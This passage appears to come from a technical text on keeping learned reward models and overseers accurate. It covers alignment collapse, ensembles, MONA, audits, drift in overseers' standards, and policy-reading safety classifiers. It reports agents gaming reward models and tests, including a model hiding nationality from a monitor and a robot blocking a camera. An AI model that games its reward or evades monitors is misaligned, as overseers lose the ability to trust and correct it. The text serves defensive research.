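Gauthier and colleagues split the predicted reward into the true reward and an error. An agent that maximizes the sum does not distinguish between them, so it moves partly toward outputs that the reward model overrates. The overseer judges some of these outputs, and retraining lowers their scores. By then the agent has moved on to other outputs that the reward model has not been trained on, and the process repeats. They call the result *alignment collapse*.

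To analyze this, let θ stand for the agent's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the agent's training objective, which is its average predicted reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. Retraining brings φ to φ*(θ), the values that best fit the overseer's answers about this agent's outputs. The objective after retraining is J(θ, φ*(θ)), so θ affects it in two ways:

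total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *parameter-steering term*, multiplies the effect of the reward model's parameters on predicted reward by the effect of the agent's behavior on those parameters. Ordinary training drops the second term.

The same split applies to a single output:

effective reward = predicted reward + g · I

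Here I is the shift in φ from training on this output a little more, and g is the direction in which shifting φ would raise the agent's average predicted reward. If the reward model overrates an output, the overseer's answer will lower its score, which tends to make the second term negative. An agent that took this into account would have less reason to choose the output.

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only how training on an output changes that output's own score. With scores instead of comparisons, the correction becomes

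−γ × (predicted reward − true reward) × s

where s measures how strongly the score responds to training and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 0.5 and s is 2. An output with a predicted reward of 8 and a true reward of 5 drops to 8 − 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 5. Another with a predicted reward of 6 and a true reward of 7 rises to 7, so the agent now prefers the better one.

The correction works well here because it uses the true reward, which only the overseer can supply. But if the overseer judged every candidate, the predictor would be unnecessary. The team therefore proposes a second version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered an output's score, the score was probably too high and may still be too high.

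#### The experiments

In the first experiment, the agent chose 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true reward. The reward model was too simple to represent that reward. Under ordinary training, the agent increasingly used the other 47 numbers to raise its predicted reward, and its true reward fell. With the correction, the agent came close to the best possible choice. A second experiment used a small neural network as the reward model and gave similar results over five runs.

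Two simpler changes also helped in the second experiment. A larger network, with layers of 256 units instead of 32, largely prevented the collapse without any correction. Keeping all of the overseer's past answers for retraining, instead of only the latest 50, also largely prevented it, although keeping 500 did not help consistently. Wolf and colleagues also got better results when they kept old answers. A team should probably try both changes before adding a new term to its training objective.

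The largest experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on 500 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote eight short responses, and the system trained it on the highest-scoring one. Another AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness.

| Comparison with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
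|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the overseer's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from the last update | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version had an unfair advantage, because it consulted the simulated overseer about all eight responses while ordinary training got an answer about only one. The second version is the practical one, and its lead is small, with a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The win rates also compare trained models only with one another, so they don't show that ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start.

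The simulated overseer was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, which preferred the response to which it assigned the higher probability. This rule is far from human judgment, and it may mean that the first correction worked partly by keeping the agent close to its starting policy. The mathematics assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, with a single lowest point. The researchers tested this assumption on the small neural network and found it false at all 81 points they examined, although their simplified correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one.

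The exact steering term also favors outputs that shift the reward model toward higher scores in general, whether or not the agent's work deserves them. An agent that followed this term could learn to manipulate its own reward model. The simplified correction mostly avoids this because it uses only each output's own score.

### Limiting the distance from the starting policy

The most common defense is to penalize the agent for moving away from its starting policy, or to limit how far it can move. Both take little extra computing, but the right limit is hard to choose. An agent that goes from switching off backups once in 10,000 jobs to doing so every time has moved log(10,000), or 9.2 nats. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, the true reward kept rising until about 20 nats, so a limit loose enough to allow all of that useful learning would also allow this failure.

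Experiments with penalties have been disappointing. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the chatbot exploited the judge at every strength. Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem they describe can also persist with such penalties.

In best-of-n sampling, a team can measure where to set the limit. Khalaf and colleagues give a method for estimating the hacking threshold from a set of outputs with both predicted and true rewards. The true rewards must come from the overseer, and the team has to measure again if the reward model or the kind of task changes.

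### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A distance limit treats all unusual outputs alike. A pessimistic score instead lowers the predicted reward of an output in proportion to how uncertain the reward model is about it:

pessimistic score = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Disagreement within an ensemble can serve as the measure of uncertainty here, as it did for choosing questions. If three models score one output 6, 6 and 7 and another 10, 9 and 2, the second has the higher average, but a cautious system would choose the first. The extra computing is small if the models share most of their parameters, as Asghari and colleagues' do, but errors that all the models share still get through. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2024 paper Gauthier and colleagues cite, put the result in their title: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

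Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty with a single reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they use the size of the error as the measure of uncertainty. To test this, they have a three-billion-parameter language model write up to 512 candidate answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512.

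| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Most familiar answer, no reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on grade-school math, the only kind of question the small network had trained on. On the other two sets, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. Pessimism can therefore limit the damage from a bad reward model, but it doesn't improve the model itself.

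The method needs no new answers from the overseer and takes about as much computing as scoring each output a second time. Its main weakness is that Yu and colleagues tested it only for choosing among the outputs of a fixed model. An agent trained against the penalized score for thousands of steps might learn to produce wrong outputs that the small network rates as familiar. A strong penalty would also discourage good but unfamiliar outputs.

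### Approving each step on its own

Some exploits take several steps. An agent might switch off an alarm in one step so that a failure ten steps later goes unnoticed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, remove the incentive for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each action earns only

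immediate reward + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer's approval takes into account how useful they expect the action to be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer at the time. If the agent switched off the alarm, it would get no reward later for the failure this concealed.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

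- A language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Under MONA its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. Under ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor did not detect it. Under MONA it did not.
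- A simulated robot earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it blocked the camera with one box, then pushed in both. With MONA it pushed in one.

The loan result is weaker evidence that agents learn to evade monitors than it appears, because the model probably already avoided mentioning nationality before training began. In one experiment the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded any mention of nationality, and the model under ordinary training still hid it.

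Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action. The method therefore does not prevent one-step exploits such as flattery. It also fails if approval depends on what actually happens next. When the team based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the agent learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy.

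MONA also requires approval for every step, which usually means another predictor with its own errors. And it prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot recognize in advance. In January 2025, the researchers considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, but agents now work on much longer tasks. The case for MONA is strongest where an agent could tamper with the evidence that later determines its reward.

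### Final checks on untouched cases

These defenses don't reveal whether the agent has found an exploit that they missed. To find out, people have to judge the finished agent's work on cases that weren't used to train it or its predictor, because results on familiar cases can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

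A final check can be small if the exploit is common. If 3% of the agent's outputs contain one, 100 random outputs have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Reading them at half an hour each would take the overseer 50 hours. Reading the outputs also reveals problems that don't show up in the scores, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies. The check will miss rare exploits and outputs that mislead the human as well as the predictor.

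A team can also spoil its final check by using it too often. Suppose it trains 20 versions of an agent, each with a true approval rate of 86%. It has the overseer judge 100 outputs from each and releases the version with the highest measured rate. Each measured rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 6.5 points too high on average. The overseer's own answers then produce the same overestimate as the scores in Smith and Winkler's example. To learn the released version's true approval rate, the team needs the overseer's answers about cases it did not use to choose that version.

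## When the overseer's standards change

Even a careful final check compares an agent's work only with the overseer's answers at the time, and the overseer may answer differently later. Suppose an agent manages a company's servers. In April the company loses a week of data and decides that nobody may delete anything without a fresh backup. In May the agent proposes the same log deletions that an engineer approved in March, and the engineer now refuses them. A predictor trained on the March answers would still approve them.

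### Shifts in cases and shifts in standards

How often each combination of case and answer comes up depends on two probabilities:

P(case and answer) = P(case) × P(answer given case)

A *shift in cases* is a change in P(case), for example when the company gives the agent a new kind of server to manage. A *shift in standards*, which statisticians call concept drift, is a change in P(answer given case), for example when the company adopts the rule about backups.

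A change in the agent's work can lower the approval rate as much as a change in the overseer's standards. Suppose 80% of the agent's deletions are log files and 20% are configuration files, and the overseer approves 95% of the log deletions and 50% of the configuration deletions. The overall approval rate is 86%. If new work raises the share of configuration files to 40%, the rate falls to 77%, although the overseer would judge every file as before. If the mix stays the same but the overseer now approves only 84% of log deletions, the rate also falls to 77%. A predictor trained on both kinds of file can still predict the overseer's answers when the mix changes, but if the overseer becomes stricter, it will wrongly approve many log deletions until someone corrects it.

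The predictor's confidence doesn't show that the overseer has become stricter, because a trained predictor computes it from the case alone and gives the same case the same score whatever the overseer's current standards. New kinds of case may lower the scores, but a predictor can also be wrong with high confidence about an unfamiliar case, as with the log deletion that breaks the billing system. The team can better detect a shift in cases by comparing the cases themselves, for example by counting configuration files, which takes none of the overseer's time. A shift in standards doesn't change the cases, so the team can detect it only from fresh answers from the overseer. An announced rule change is a warning, but the team still has to learn how people apply the new rule.

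### New rules and new reviewers

Online platforms often revise their rules about what users may post, and the rules can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social media platform, and about 26,000 in Meta's. A revision may change a single exception. Most past decisions then remain good training data, but the few that the change affects now train the predictor to give the wrong answer.

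New staff can change the answers even if the rules stay the same. In the same study, two researchers independently judged 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was high at 0.81, but a third researcher still had to settle their disagreements. If one of the two replaced the other as overseer, some answers would change immediately.

### Criteria that develop during grading

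Seeing a model's outputs can also change an overseer's standards. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine software practitioners to build automatic tests of a language model's outputs. Most of them worked on a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, wrote several tests for each one, and kept the tests that best matched each practitioner's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades.

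People needed criteria to grade the outputs but discovered many of them by grading, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people first rejected any output that contained an item other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns. Some participants changed their earlier grades. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with previous grades, so consistent answers can hide a change of mind.

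The study followed nine people in sessions of about an hour, so it cannot show whether criteria settle after a few hundred cases. It suggests, though, that the first answers in a starting set are the least reliable. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. A team that needs 3,000 starting answers could have the overseer judge 50 practice cases, write down the criteria they used, and judge the same 50 again. At a minute per case, the 100 judgments would take less than two hours.

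Some of people's criteria also depended on which outputs they had seen. The overseer may therefore adopt new criteria when a new version of an agent has new kinds of faults.

### Preferences that the AI system influences

An AI system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which one fixed reward function scores every action. In the extended model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences, and each action can alter that state.

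In one example, Bob does not want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates the action −100, but the theory turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further one +100. The total is zero after two rounds and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three rounds ahead.

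Rating everything by Bob's original wishes avoids this outcome, but if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, even if he later had doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would repeat that he wants more conspiracy theories.

They compare eight answers to the question of whose wishes should count, and find a serious problem with each.

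| Wishes that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's wishes at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| Their wishes at the end | Objections they made earlier no longer count |
| Their wishes at the start | The system may lock in wishes they would have outgrown |
| The wishes they would have had without the system | The system cannot help them improve on those wishes |
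| Their wishes at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their wishes now, with no planning ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, remains attractive |
| One version of their wishes, selected as the correct one | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
| Every version, so that the system acts only if all of them prefer the result to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

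The choice is disputed partly because the ratings alone do not show whether influence is good. Suppose the system instead talks Bob into exercising regularly, which he hates at first but later values. The ratings could be identical, yet many people would approve of this influence. Others would object that Bob had asked the system to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general definition of the best behavior when preferences change, though they point out that people usually help one another acceptably without one.

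The same problem can arise with an agent's overseer. After a year of reviewing an agent's code, an engineer may accept a style they once found unreadable. They may have learned to appreciate it or given up objecting. Fresh answers can show that the engineer's standards have changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. A team could give the same cases to colleagues who do not work with the agent, as a rough guide to what the engineer would think without the agent's influence. It could also show the engineer their old answers and reasons, then ask which they still agree with.

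### Detecting a shift

To find out whether standards have changed, a team can ask the overseer some old questions again:

1. Set aside about 100 old cases with the overseer's answers. Include ordinary cases, borderline ones and the most damaging kinds of action.
2. Every month or two, mix these cases with new ones and have the overseer judge them again without seeing the earlier answers.
3. Every week, have the overseer judge a random sample of new cases.
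4. Compare the repeated answers with the earlier ones, and this week's agreement between predictor and overseer with that of previous weeks.

| Answers to the old cases | Agreement on new cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No important change |
| Steady | Falling | The cases have changed, or the agent has found an error in the predictor |
| Changing | Falling | The overseer's standards have changed |
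| Changing | Steady | Standards have changed for cases that are now rare |

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a system for screening the inputs and outputs of AI agents, tests revised policies on similar sets of cases: a "golden" set of clear cases, an adversarial set that includes difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. Clear cases help catch a predictor that has broken, but they are a poor way to detect gradual changes in standards because the overseer is unlikely to change their mind about them.

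Some of the repeated answers will differ from the originals even if the overseer's standards have not changed. Ordinary inconsistency should turn approvals into refusals about as often as the reverse, provided the team did not choose the cases by their first answers. Suppose 12 of the 100 answers have changed. Six changes in each direction would be no evidence of a shift. If 11 approvals have become refusals and one refusal has become an approval, the overseer has probably become stricter, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 6 times in 1,000.

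A tired overseer can seem to have become more lenient, so the team should repeat the old cases under conditions similar to the original ones, not at the end of a long day before a deadline.

#### How long it takes to be sure

Random audits detect a change more slowly. Suppose a smaller agent makes 10,000 decisions a week, the overseer audits 200 of them, and agreement falls from 92% one week to 88% the next. The standard error of the difference is

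√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.030

or 3.0 percentage points. The fall of 4 points is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors. Even if nothing had changed, about one week in 11 would show a fall at least this large, so a single week doesn't settle the matter. If agreement stays at 88%, longer periods make the comparison clearer.

| Weeks compared on each side of the change | Standard error, in points | Size of the fall, in standard errors |
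|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

This comparison assumes the team knows when the change happened. A team that tries many possible dates every week will eventually find a convincing fall in agreement by chance. Quality engineers avoid this with a running score called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each disagreement adds log(0.12 / 0.08), or 0.405, to the score, and each agreement adds log(0.88 / 0.92), or −0.0445. These numbers measure how much better each answer fits an agreement rate of 88% than one of 92%. If the score is below zero at the end of a week, the team resets it to zero.

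A typical week at 92% agreement has 16 disagreements and lowers the total by about 1.7, so the total usually stays near zero. A typical week at 88% has 24 disagreements and raises it by about 1.9. If the team sets the alarm at log(100), or about 4.6, false alarms will come at least 100 weeks apart on average. After a real fall to 88%, the total reaches about 1.9, 3.8 and 5.7 in successive typical weeks, so the alarm sounds after the third. By then the agent has made 30,000 decisions, and the predictor has made about 1,200 more errors than it would have without the change.

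The delay depends on how quickly audits accumulate. The larger agent in the earlier examples, with 200 audits a day, would reach the same 600 audits in three days. A fall half as large takes about four times as many audits to detect.

Overall agreement may barely change if the new standard affects only a few cases. If deletions make up 3% of decisions and the overseer begins to refuse all of them, agreement falls by at most 3 points. A weekly audit of 200 decisions would include only about six deletions, but a core set with 30 old deletions would reveal the change in a single sitting.

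### Updating the predictor

The simplest response is to discard every answer from before the change and retrain on new ones. This removes the outdated answers but also the many that are still right. Wolf et al. and Gauthier et al. found that keeping old answers helped, but their simulated overseers never changed their standards.

A gentler approach is to give older answers less weight:

weight = (1/2)^(age / half-life)

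Suppose the overseer gives 200 answers a week and the half-life is eight weeks. The weights then add up to about 2,400, which is plenty of data for many predictors. But eight weeks after a change in standards, answers from before it still carry half the total weight. With a half-life of two weeks, they would carry about 6%, but the weights would add up to only about 680. The best half-life depends on how often standards change, which the team may not know in advance.

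Relabeling a core set usually wastes less. Suppose the overseer judges 200 old cases again and changes 24 of 30 answers about deletions but only 12 of 170 about everything else. Ordinary inconsistency could explain those 12 changes, so the team can keep the old answers that aren't about deletions and replace the ones that are. If 3% of the 3,000 starting answers concern deletions, the overseer has 90 to redo, which takes an hour and a half. The method works less well when an overseer has become slightly stricter about everything, because no group of old answers is clearly out of date.

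After any of these steps, engineers have to retrain a predictor that learned its standards from labeled examples. A predictor that reads the written rules each time it judges a case can follow a new rule as soon as someone changes the text.

### Predictors that read the written rules

In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, an ordinary safety classifier learns the rules indirectly, from thousands of examples that people labeled according to them, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. The new models instead take a policy and a piece of content as input, reason about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. They are modeled on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments.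 OpenAI can change this tool's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from a test in which a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it reached the right verdict under every policy.

| Model | Accuracy under all policies at once |
|---|---|
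| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the new models. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing, as much as 16% of the total for some recent launches, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to pick out the content that needs it. OpenAI's tests measured how well the models apply a policy, but not whether their verdicts change when the policy changes.

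Majumdar and colleagues compared written rules with past decisions as a guide for AI moderators. On a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with the best choice of past decisions. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were right. Using past decisions cost about three times as much. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 27 of the posts broke the rules, so the scores are imprecise, but detailed rules helped every model. Written rules are therefore better mostly because they are cheaper to run and easier to change.

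#### Whether the verdict changes with the rule

The most direct test is to change a rule and keep the case the same. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a larger model trained to apply users' own rules, switched in only 36%. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

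In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on images that one policy permits and another forbids. A nude photograph, for example, might be acceptable in medical education but not in a family app. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict under both, so it never gets both right, while random guessing gets both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Pairs with both verdicts right |
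|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized safety model | 3.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random guessing, which suggests that it often gave the same verdict under both policies. GuardReasoner had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 on the same test, so an ordinary accuracy test can miss this failure.

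PolicyShiftGuard did well mainly because Song and colleagues trained it on pairs of this kind. They penalized the model unless it gave an image a clearly higher violation score under the policy that forbids the image than under the one that permits it. Without the penalty, the model's F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2. *SingGuard* (2026) describes similar training data, in which researchers narrow a rule, broaden it or add an exemption, then work out the correct label again.

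Rules that must be combined are harder for models than rules that stand alone. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote policies at three levels of difficulty for 1,000 conversations and asked models to list every rule each conversation broke. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
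|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Similar rules in invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Predicting approval is easier than this test, because it takes only one correct yes or no, while a typical conversation in the test broke about six rules. The test's policies were also written in invented terms, which few companies use. But real policies are full of exceptions, and OpenAI's model could handle those only when the researchers arranged the relevant rules for it and asked about each one separately. With about 29 rules per policy, that takes about 29 questions per case.

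Models also struggle with rules that permit what their safety training discourages. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested over 20 models with different rules for different settings. For example, the rules prohibited general insults in shopping reviews but allowed them in a live esports chat. The models often failed to change their judgments to match the rules, especially when the rules departed from general safety norms. A company may therefore need to check its predictor more carefully after relaxing a rule than after tightening one.

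Newer models may do better on all of these tests, and a team can test its own predictor before a new rule takes effect. *Persona Guardrail* runs the revised policy alongside the current one to find the cases whose verdicts would change. If the overseer judges 50 of these, along with some that should have changed but did not, the team learns whether the predictor applies the new rule correctly. If the revised policy fails, the current one stays in force.

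A predictor that relies on written rules can adapt only to changes that someone writes down. If overseers become stricter without updating the rules, or a new reviewer interprets a word differently, the predictions stay the same. The team therefore still needs the audits and the repeated cases, and can use them to find rules that need rewriting.

### Learning when a developer wants to be asked

How often developers want an agent to interrupt them also changes. They often find out how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while, and they may want more after a mistake or on a more important task. Few people would revise a written policy each time. Hedwig, the programming agent that learns from its user's approvals and refusals, tries to follow such changes. Before building it, Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of programming agents. Eleven wanted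 the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

After a developer refuses a few changes to one file, Hedwig is more likely to ask about that file. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to a program's public interface, without erasing everything else Hedwig has learned. This safeguard is useful because a developer who has just found a serious mistake should not have to refuse a dozen more proposals before Hedwig becomes careful.

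Hedwig reduces its check-ins when a developer's approval rate reaches 90%, but that rate could be slow to reflect a change in the developer's standards. Suppose a developer has approved 475 of 500 actions, or 95%, and then starts refusing half. The rate would fall below 90% after about 63 more decisions if it covers the whole history, but after about six if it covers only the latest 50. Shukla and colleagues suggest using a recent window, or giving recent decisions more weight, as future work. They tested Hedwig only with invented developers whose preferences stayed the same, so nobody yet knows how quickly it would adapt to a real person who changed their mind.
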